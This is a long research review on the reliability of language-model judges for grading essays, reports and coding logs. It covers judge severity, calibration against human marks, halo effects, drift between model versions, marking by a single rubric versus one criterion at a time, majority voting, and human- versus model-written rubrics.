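The test rules out large changes in the ranking of the judges but can't rule out moderate ones. On the full set of essays, the kappas of all twelve judges lie between 0.18 and 0.38, and a swap counted only if it covered more than half of that range. The kappas of neighbouring judges are too close to separate, which may be the more useful result for someone choosing a judge. Two of the cheaper models, both from Meta, came first and second.

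### Where the differences between marks come from

If one mark is 520 and another is 680, the second essay may be better. The first judge may also be harsher, or may dislike something about that particular essay, or may simply give another mark when asked again. A *variance decomposition* estimates how much each of these adds to the differences between marks. It needs a crossed design with repeated marking, because otherwise some of the sources can't be told apart. For the Brazilian essays it gives:

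| Source of the differences | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judges' overall severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges being harsher on some topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated marking by the same judge | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The square root of a variance gives its typical size in points. A judge's average typically differs from the panel's by about 64 points. After correcting for that difference, the judge's assessment of a particular essay typically differs from the panel's by another 59 points. Marking the same essay again changes the score by about 43 points.

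Severity therefore accounts for 16.7% of the variance, compared with 0.2% for differences between judges in Lin's experiment. Lin's figure is lower partly because the questions varied widely in difficulty, but Lin's judges also gave more similar average marks. The averages of the twelve judge configurations, cheap and expensive, ranged from 0.845 to 0.889 of full marks. That is a spread of 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 21.9 for the judges of the Brazilian essays.

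### Why the judges agreed in Taiwan and not in Brazil

The answer key is the obvious explanation, and Lin's second ablation supports it, since the judges agreed less without the official answer. But markers who share a key can still disagree. The three examiners in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* all had the official answers. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 on the two questions where the grading regulation settled how to mark, but −0.34, worse than chance, on the question with the missing citation.

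Judges don't always diverge more when there is no key. Lin's judges stayed about as close together on the questions without criteria as on the others, even though most of those questions also had no key. So something besides the key must explain the difference between the two studies.

One possible explanation is the difference in panels. Lin used only four judges, counting both cheap and frontier models, from two companies, while Sunkavalli used twelve from four companies and several generations. A small panel can agree by luck. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were only 19 points apart on the Brazilian essays, while Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 were 133 apart, so a study that used only the two Opus models would have found almost no judge effect.

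The essays also differ, since students wrote Sunkavalli's and language models wrote Lin's, which were probably fluent and free of obvious mistakes. Harsh and lenient judges may give similar marks to an essay with few faults and disagree only about how many marks to deduct for a fault. Neither study tested this.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) shows that differences between judges can matter much more for some kinds of material than for others. The same four judges marked translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions on a scale of 1 to 5. Differences between them explained 0.6% of the variance for translations and 43.8% for summaries.

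Part of that contrast comes from the texts. Most were human-written reference texts of similar quality, so the judges account for a larger share of the variation in scores. The translations also included a large set of machine output of uneven quality. Without it, the judges' share for translations rises to 4.8%, still far below the figure for summaries.

The key probably accounts for part of the gap between 0.2% and 16.7%, but no experiment separates its effect from those of the panel and the essays. A researcher would have to give one broad panel the same student answers with and without a key. Until then, an evaluator grading analysis without a key should assume that the choice of judge can change the marks a great deal, and should check whether it does.

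### What repeated marking improves

Evaluators often ask a judge to mark an answer several times and then average the marks. This reduces only the last entry in the variance table. If the judges are a random draw from a larger population of similar models, the error in an essay's average mark is:

error variance = (4,048 + 245 + 3,471) ÷ number of judges + 1,877 ÷ total number of calls

A single call to one judge has a typical error of 98 points. Averaging three calls to the same judge reduces it to 92, whereas averaging one call to each of three judges reduces it to 57. Repeated calls bring the average closer to that judge's own typical mark, which for a harsh judge might be 150 points too low.

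Adding more judges of the same kind also has a limit. It would bring the result closer to the average that a very large panel of similar models would give. The formula measures error from that average, which is too low, since the twelve judges together averaged 88 points below the human marks.

Nine of the twelve judges reached the usual standard for reliability, 0.80, with one call, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between calls came from the *temperature* setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's severity by more than 9 points.

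*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem on simulated marks, where the true sources of error are known. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But when other acceptable models and prompt wordings were counted as sources of error, the reliability of a single mark was 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

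Kishore also made all the simulated judges favour long answers, a shared bias that averaging their marks can't remove. None of the reliability or agreement statistics revealed it, and the combined marks still passed the usual tests of agreement with human markers. Kishore found the bias only by checking whether the gap between model and human marks grew with answer length.

### Judges compared with a second human marker

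Sunkavalli had predicted that the judges would be about as accurate as a trained person. The benchmark was the root-mean-square error between the two human markers of each American set, which is the square root of the average squared difference between their scores. Squaring the differences makes large errors count for more. The table shows the judge with the smallest error on each set.

| Essay set | Best judge's error | Error between the two human markers |
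|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The sets use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The best judge beat the human benchmark on one of the four sets, and even that slightly overstates the judges' performance, because the best of eleven was chosen after the results were known. However, the judges were tested without any correction for severity, while the human markers had been trained on the rubric.

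### What one judge's own marks can't show

The variance table comes from *generalizability theory*. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with the older classical test theory, which combines all the error in a mark into a single term. Some reliability statistics in both theories need only one round of marking and no human marks, so they are easy to obtain and tempting to use.

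Besides KR-20, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* examines two such statistics that look like the chance of a correct pass-or-fail decision. It uses 210 short science answers, each built from a known set of statements, so that the correct verdict on every item of a ten-item checklist is known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged them, returning usable verdicts for 180. With a pass mark of five items, the results were:

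| | Haiku's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail decisions that were correct | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Both statistics are better for the fallible judge than for the perfect one because neither measures a judge's accuracy. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it falls when many answers lie close to that mark. The Livingston–Lewis method treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a longer possible list and counts chance variation in which items were chosen as error. That variation may matter to an examining board, but someone checking a judge needs to know whether it applied these ten items correctly.

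When only one judge marks the answers, using only one instruction, no formula can separate its mistakes from real differences between answers and between checklist items. Describing how the judge marks requires either known correct verdicts or some variation in the marking, such as a second judge or a reworded instruction.

Knowing the correct verdicts also tells an evaluator more about a judge's mistakes. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. Of its 85 mistakes, 25 fell on just five of the 130 checklist items. These results show that Haiku is too generous and identify the items to rewrite. The answers were artificial, though, and repeated the same sentences word for word, so a judge would probably make more mistakes on ordinary prose.

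### The wording of the instruction

Running the same prompt again can't show whether the marks depend on its wording. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead*, the judge marked 20 answers twice and gave identical scores. The paper therefore proposes marking the same answers under three paraphrases of the instruction. This study has only been simulated so far, and the simulation suggests that three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

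Sunkavalli tried a second wording of the rubric in each language with eleven judges, which gives 55 pairs of judges to compare. The new wording changed which judge was harsher in about 3 pairs in Portuguese and about 12 in English. A claim that one judge is harsher than another on the American essays may therefore hold for only one version of the prompt.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features of wording, such as whether the prompt calls the model an expert. None of the six consistently raised agreement between judges.

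*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varies the marking in smaller ways, with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. But it also treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead* objects that a competent judge could miss that threshold simply because the answers were similar in quality.

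### New versions of the same judge

Companies replace their models every few months, so the judge in a year-long evaluation may change without anyone deciding to change it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. In every pair, the two models differed in severity by more than chance would explain.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 45 more points than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 fewer than Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite gave 125 more than Nova Lite. Llama 4 Maverick gave 71 fewer than Llama 3.3 70B, and Opus 4.6 gave 19 fewer than Opus 4.5. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so some of these differences may come from the software around them.

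Agreement with the human marks, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity shifted. Someone who tracked only agreement would often have noticed a change, but they would not have known the size or direction of the shift in severity, which they would need to correct the marks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a similar pre-registered test on machine-learning research proposals, using three pairs of downloadable models whose weights could not change during the study. The newer models were not reliably harsher here either. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and Gemma 4 was neither clearly harsher nor clearly more lenient than Gemma 3 on the main set of proposals.

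Mistral Small 3.2 failed in another way. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different and specific explanation for each one. Its average score was only moderately higher than its predecessor's, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

Zhang and Yang conclude that a new version of a model can shift all the scores, rank the answers differently, or stop distinguishing between them. Only the first problem is easy to correct. For Qwen and Gemma, a formula that converted old scores into new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

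Switching to the new versions also replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30%, although much of that turnover would have happened anyway if the same version had marked twice. The change of version added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

A fixed set of answers with human marks can reveal such a change. If a company's chatbot starts getting lower scores, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regularly re-mark a set of old answers mixed in with the new ones. The old answers stay the same, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. In Sunkavalli's data, re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus models took about 100 essays.

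### Calibrating a judge on human-marked essays

The simplest way to correct severity is to have people mark a small sample, measure the judge's average offset and subtract it from all later marks. Sunkavalli tried this after the pre-registered analysis, on essays kept out of the sample. Without correction, the judges' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 human-marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

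So most of the gain came from the first ten essays, and about 160 points of error remained. Adjusting the spread of the judge's marks as well reduced the error to 154. A more flexible method, matching the judge's whole distribution of marks to the human one, did worse at 178, apparently because it fitted the quirks of a small sample.

Calibration is much better at removing false differences between groups. If a school had switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false drop on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of trials.

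Decisions about individual students improved less. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human mark but failed by uncalibrated Nova Lite's. Calibration on 100 essays reduced that to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so 26% of the essays still got the wrong result.

Some of those errors may be in the human marks, since each Brazilian essay had only one. Nova Lite was also the harshest of the cheaper judges. But the American essays suggest that the problem extends beyond Nova Lite and the Brazilian marks. When one trained person's marks were the standard on set 1, the other trained person wrongly failed 4% of the essays, and the uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%.

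Subtracting a constant can't correct a judge whose offset varies. On two of the four American sets, the judges were harsher on better essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska found in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) that the offset can also depend on the trait being marked. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B marked English learners' essays 1.04 points too low for grammar but only 0.12 too low for cohesion, so it would need a separate correction for each trait.

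Kucia and colleagues also measured how many human-marked essays are needed to show that a judge has an offset. Five or ten were enough for the typical combination of model, quality and prompt, but some combinations needed hundreds. Small samples are enough when the offset is large, which is also when correcting it helps most.

A judge with a small average offset can still mark badly. On another set of learners' essays, Llama 3.1 70B's content marks were only 0.18 points too high on average, yet their weighted kappa with the human marks was 0.39. Its errors went in both directions, so calibration could subtract almost nothing.

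### The halo result that reversed

To measure halo, Sunkavalli removed the part of each mark predicted by the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. If the remainders for different competencies are still correlated, the judge is probably letting one overall impression affect all the marks.

In the pre-registered comparison, the judges showed more halo than trained human markers, with an average correlation between residuals of 0.264 against 0.148. But the judges' figure came from Brazilian essays with five competencies, and the human figure came from two American sets with other rubrics.

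Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the same American essays as the humans, on the same qualities, and the result reversed. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on set 7, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers, and 0.37 on set 8, against 0.53 and 0.59. On both sets, no judge had more halo than the human marker with the higher figure.

The reversed result is also uncertain. The human markers' figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them separately, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the judges, although the human marks were the same. A measure this sensitive to the analysis can't settle whether judges or people have more halo. Sunkavalli treats the question as open and acknowledges running the second comparison only after seeing the first, at a reviewer's suggestion.

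The evidence that a change of procedure reduces halo is better, because the same judges marked the same essays both ways. Six of the cheaper judges marked 125 Brazilian essays again, with a separate request for each competency. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli does not report whether the marks, now more independent across competencies, also came closer to the human marks.

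## Marking the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time

Marking each criterion in a separate request reduced the halo effect for most of Sunkavalli's judges, but researchers who study accuracy disagree about whether to do it. RAND researchers recommend giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark, while Autorubric sends each criterion separately.

The disagreement is partly about two different choices. The first is whether a judge returns one overall mark or a verdict on each criterion. The second is whether a judge that returns separate verdicts gives them all in one reply or gets a new request for each. With the bus checklist, a judge could read the answer once and return four verdicts, or read it four times and return one verdict each time.

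### RAND's five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of producing a mark:

- *Single rubric.* The judge receives the question, the answer and the full rubric in one request and returns one mark.
- *Metaprompting.* A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The new essay rubric told the judge to be Dr Elena Vargas, an invented assessment specialist with ten years' experience, and gave rules for five aspects of writing.
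- *List of items.* The judge decides, in separate requests, whether the answer contains each item on the experts' list. A program adds up the verdicts.
- *Criteria decomposition.* A model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, an algorithm sets their weights, and a person reviews the result.
- *Prompt optimisation.* DSPy, a software library, tries out variants of the instructions and keeps the ones that produce the smallest error on practice answers.

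The last two methods need marked answers for tuning, but expert marks are scarce. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 write answers meant to deserve a particular mark, and kept an answer only if a second model gave it that mark.

They tested the methods on four sets of answers that people had already marked:

| Set | Answers | Human marks |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by American school students | Two or three expert markers, scale of 1 to 6 |
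| HarmBench | 596 replies by language models to harmful requests | Three people, combined scale of 0 to 3 |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers about laboratory biology | Three biologists with doctorates, lists of 1 to 22 items |
| TwistDNA | 70 logs of models trying to order DNA from a supplier | One of three biologists, scale of 0 to 6 |

The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families. All five are now old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering.

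The researchers measured the normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts' mark as a share of the scale. These are the errors for GPT-4.1:

| | Single rubric | Separate criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4% | 13.6% (decomposition) | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| HarmBench | 9.8% | 23.5% (decomposition) | 43.6% | 46.9% |
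| BioTAQ | 12.0% | 14.4% (list of items) | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| TwistDNA | 3.8% | 8.6% (list of items) | 13.3% | 18.8% |

An error of 3.8% on TwistDNA is about a quarter of a point. Across all five judges, the single rubric's error ranged from 3.8% to 26.3%. The single rubric had a smaller error than separate criteria in 17 of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset.

Dev and colleagues report, as their headline figure, that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. They measured that reduction against weaker judges: GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA, and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, on HarmBench. Both judges also used the single rubric, so the figure mostly reflects the benefit of a better model. Evidence for the single rubric has to come from comparisons within one model, like those in the table.

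Even these comparisons are an imperfect test of marking one criterion at a time. Criteria decomposition also changed the rubric, because a model wrote the new criteria and an algorithm tuned their weights on invented answers. If the new criteria were poor, the marks would have been worse however many requests the judge received.

Some of the worst results also seem to come from broken prompts. With DSPy's prompts on TwistDNA, four of the five judges had the same average error, 18.8%, and their differences from the baseline judge matched to four decimal places. Models that were really assessing the logs would be unlikely to agree so exactly. The prompts probably made them give the same marks whatever they read, so this result is weak evidence about prompt optimisation in general.

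The list of items is a cleaner test because it keeps the experts' own criteria. On BioTAQ, the two full-sized GPT models did slightly better with the whole rubric, and the three smaller models did better with the list. Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria at once. But only Haiku's gain is large for a sample of 48 answers, and on TwistDNA all five judges did worse with the list.

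The list method's error also fell as the lists got longer, partly because each verdict counts for less of the mark on a longer list. One wrong verdict moves the mark by the whole scale on a one-item list, but by only 5% of the scale on a list of 20.

### The pilot with non-experts

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 and the single rubric with six non-experts. Three administrative assistants each marked 47 essays after a short training session, and three research assistants each marked all 48 biology answers.

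GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts', a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, its raw average error was 5.3 points lower, but adjusting for individual graders reduced the difference to 1.5 points, which was not significant. Three people per task are too few to represent non-experts in general. The cost difference is much clearer. Marking 47 essays cost $300 at the assistants' hourly rate and about 19 cents with GPT-4.1.

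Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, with the list of items as an option for small models and long lists. They applied the same thinking to RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, arguing when they released it that evaluators need more reliable graders rather than more complex ones. The tool tests the judge on material whose ambiguities or nuances might mislead it, so that evaluators can find its weaknesses before they interpret its marks.

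### The case for separate verdicts

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch give three reasons for marking each criterion separately. Separate marking limits halo effects and makes the judge less likely to confuse different qualities. It also lets evaluators calculate agreement for each criterion and find the unreliable ones. Finally, it shows developers which requirements a system fails, so they can work on those.

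Their results illustrate the second reason. When two judges marked the long research reports, they disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth. An overall mark would have hidden this difference. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash detected 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

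To illustrate the third reason, they had a small model write peer reviews of ten papers from a one-line instruction. A second model then revised the instruction, using a list of the criteria the reviews had failed. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. The same rubric guided the revision and measured the gain, so the reviews may have improved mainly in ways the rubric rewards. A different judge, marking newly written reviews, found a smaller rise, from 0.58 to 0.74.

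None of these experiments compared separate requests with a single one. Only the first reason depends on separate requests, because verdicts returned in a single reply also show which criteria are unreliable and which ones a system fails.

### The same criteria in one request or several

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) later compared the two methods directly in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They used 1,021 texts with human marks from seven public datasets, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies, dialogues and essays by English learners. Three cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, marked every text both ways. Both methods used the same wording for the criteria and produced a verdict on each one, but marking the whole rubric at once reduced the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021.

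The texts form nine sets, which gives 27 comparisons for the three judges. In 16 of them, accuracy was the same to within 5 points. Seven were too uncertain to classify, and four showed a clear difference:

| Judge and texts | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric |
|---|---|
| Luna, learners' essays | +5.9 points |
| Gemini, learners' essays | +6.1 points |
| Luna, long answers to questions | −5.3 points |
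| Gemini, replies by AI assistants | −4.5 points |

The two gains are the firmer results, since they remain significant after correcting for 27 comparisons. Both judges marked the essays far too harshly, but somewhat less so with the whole rubric, so the gains may come more from milder marking than from better reading. Luna's marks were on average 1.28 levels too low with separate requests and 1.05 too low with a single request. With the single request, its accuracy rose for syntax and vocabulary but fell for cohesion, from 44.6% to 32.6%. Without the essays, no judge was reliably better with either method.

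Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the criteria when it saw the whole rubric than when it saw one criterion at a time, though these changes mostly cancelled each other out. In a smaller sample, repeating an identical whole-rubric request changed only 13.8% of verdicts.

With Luna and Gemini, marking each criterion in a separate request cost about 1.8 times as much as marking the whole rubric at once. With DeepSeek, it cost 1.2 times as much. Cost rose much less than the number of requests, which increased fivefold, because most of the cost comes from the text the judges generate, including their reasoning, and they generate some for every criterion under both methods.

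### Long reports and longer logs

The texts in that comparison were short, and the longest of those marked on graded levels had 1,114 words. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer material. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 items, each with a text, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the text meets it.

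Of these items, 1,615 concern deep-research reports, which AI systems write after searching many sources. The reports average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The other 843 concern agentic coding, where a model works on a software project by reading files, running tools and changing code. The judge reads a log of the whole process, and these logs average 49,400 tokens.

Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and the researchers then settled the disagreements. They had already removed criteria that called for a subjective preference, lacked the necessary information or combined several conditions, so the results apply to fairly clear criteria. Judges would probably do worse on vaguer ones about the quality of an argument.

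Because the coding logs meet 83% of their criteria, Peng and colleagues use *balanced accuracy* instead of percent agreement. This is the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so always answering "met" gives 50%. They calculate this for each type of criterion and average the results:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
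| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 91.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| *Average of the two human groups* | *94.5%* | *90.5%* |

The human figures look slightly better than they should because the final labels come from the same people's verdicts. Even so, the best judges come close to matching them. Nearly all the judges perform similarly on the reports, but their performance differs clearly on the coding logs.

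The type of criterion matters too. GPT-5.4 reached 95.1% on criteria about a report's format and 86.4% on those about its logic. Most of the other judges also did worse on logic than on format, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both.

Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Judges sometimes passed work that met only part of a criterion. Gemini, for instance, passed a report that was supposed to stay within 2019–2023 because it stated that time frame, even though some of its evidence was older. Judges also added requirements that weren't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a software filter correctly because it didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard.

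### Stricter instructions and several criteria per request

Peng and colleagues tested different ways of using the judges, with six of the models and a fifth of the data. They first told the judges to be either strict, accepting only explicit and complete evidence, or flexible, accepting any equivalent wording. Neither instruction changed balanced accuracy on the reports by more than 4 points.

On the coding logs, the strict instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Kimi was the strongest of the six on the logs, yet its score changed more than GPT-OSS's, which counts against the researchers' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. A strict instruction may instead help judges that are too lenient and harm those that aren't, so it needs testing on each judge.

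They then tried *batching*, which means putting several criteria into one request. On the reports, the effect on a judge's score ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3, and scores did not fall steadily as the batches grew. With four criteria per request, every judge stayed within 2 points of its score with one criterion per request.

The losses on the coding logs were much larger. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per request and 35.4 with five. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two and 31.3 with four. If Kimi started near the 84.3% it scored on the full benchmark, it would have scored about 53% with four criteria per request, hardly better than a judge that marks every criterion as met.

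These figures are imprecise because few criteria in the logs are unmet. A fifth of the data contains only about 29 unmet criteria, spread over four types, so one changed verdict can move the score by nearly 2 points. But every judge was less accurate with four or five criteria per request, often by more than 10 points, which is too large a drop for a few changed verdicts to explain.

A likely reason is that the evidence is scattered through the log. To check whether a coding model always read a file before editing it, the judge has to find every edit and check whether the model had read that file earlier. With five such criteria, it has to do five different searches before it replies.

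### Why a majority vote may not help

Another way to use extra requests is to ask several judges about the same criterion and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges each mark 80% of criteria correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to almost 90%. If all three make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 80%. If 12 criteria in every 100 mislead all three judges, and each judge's other eight mistakes are independent, the majority is right 86% of the time.

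The same reasoning applies to asking one judge several times. If it has a 90% chance of being right on a criterion, three votes raise that to 97%. If it has only a 40% chance, three votes reduce it to 35%, and nine votes to 27%.

Peng and colleagues saw this when the same judge voted repeatedly. Voting added at most 1.2 points on the reports and up to 4.5 on the coding logs, where most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the criteria. A single vote was correct on 10.5% of those, and a majority of three on 6.5%.

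A panel of different models should do better if the models make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much the mistakes differ using *decision models*, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. One decision model, Jev, was often about as accurate as the LLM judges, which cost 16 to 325 times as much.

The researchers took Jev's 84 most confident wrong graded verdicts, 12 from each of seven sets, and compared them with the three LLM judges' marks on the same criteria. The judges had given the same wrong mark in 242 of 252 cases, or 96%. Based on how often the judges gave that mark to comparable texts, the expected figure was about 50%. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

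Some of these "errors" may be disputes over the right mark. Where several people had marked the text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on criteria they disagreed about. Voting still doesn't correct such errors when the judges all interpret a disputed criterion the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was clearly more accurate than its best single member. Shared errors also limited *cascades*, in which the cheap model passes its uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. Cascades often saved money, but they improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the second judge was one of the three cheap LLMs.

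RuVerBench, by contrast, seems to show that different judges make mostly different errors. The average overlap in errors among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 was only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent mistakes would produce roughly 4% and 7%, so the judges share more errors than chance would produce. A vote among the three might well still help, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by one judge.

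A panel also needs members of similar quality. In *Autorubric*, a vote among Gemini 3 Flash and two weaker models matched 57.1% of the reference labels, while Gemini alone matched 60.4%.

### When separate requests are worth the cost

Text length is the clearest guide so far to whether to mark all the criteria in one request or each in a separate request. On texts of up to about a thousand words, the two methods were about equally accurate. On reports of around 7,000 tokens, using separate requests had a small and mixed effect, and on logs of around 50,000 tokens it was far better. But the logs differ from the reports in more than length, and no study has varied length alone.

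Separate requests also cost the most for long texts, because the judge must reread the whole text for each criterion. Marking a typical coding log on ten criteria takes about half a million tokens. Many providers charge less when a request begins with the same text as a recent one. Rao and Callison-Burch's requests put the criterion before the answer, so the charge for Luna included the full price of almost every answer each time. Putting the answer first should reduce the cost.

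The kind of criterion determines what to split. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. Each judge worked in a single request, but the instructions differed. The judge assessed the answer as a whole, checked each claim in the answer against the reference, or checked whether the answer covered each claim in the reference. On one dataset, half of the answers left out part of the reference:

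| Judge | Answer as a whole | Each claim in the answer | Each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Checking the answer's claims can't reveal what is missing. In the bus example, everything in answer A is reasonable, so a judge that went through it claim by claim would find no fault. The judge would need the checklist to notice that A never addresses whether the new passengers used to drive. On another dataset, where the wrong answers repeated common misconceptions, checking the answer's claims worked at least as well as judging the answer as a whole.

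Zhang created the incomplete answers mechanically and counted any omission as a fault. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, checking the answer's claims worked slightly better than judging the answer as a whole. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much an omission matters before choosing what to split.

A general description of quality, like the one used for the PERSUADE essays, has no ready-made list of criteria to split. Using a model-written list made every RAND judge less accurate on those essays, though only slightly for GPT-4.1. For a policy memo of a few pages with an expert's checklist, one request that returns a verdict on every criterion is a reasonable default. It costs less than separate requests and still shows which criteria the judge gets wrong. Criteria about critical analysis need the most checking against human marks, because the judges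 in *Autorubric* disagreed most on them, even with a separate request for each criterion.

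## Rubrics written by people compared with rubrics written by models

An expert's checklist takes time to write, and an evaluation with hundreds of questions needs one for each. Many evaluators therefore ask a language model to write the criteria as well as apply them. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), model judges picked the better of two answers far more often with human-written criteria than with criteria they had written themselves. The researchers chose unusually difficult pairs, however, and others have since found ways to generate much better criteria.

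### How RubricBench selects its pairs

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about code, science, safety and general matters. They come from existing collections in which each pair already has a preferred answer. Most pairs in those collections are easy, so the researchers kept a pair only if it had at least one of three features:

- The request makes several demands, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to grandparents, for example, means avoiding jargon.
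- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.
- The final result can't settle which answer is better, because a correct conclusion may hide faulty steps.

Annotators then wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Two people worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

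*Accuracy* here is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the preferred answer. Guessing gives 50%, but a judge that favors long or neat answers can score lower, because the researchers selected pairs in which those answers are the worse ones.

### The same judges with and without human criteria

The table shows each judge's accuracy with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human one:

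| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
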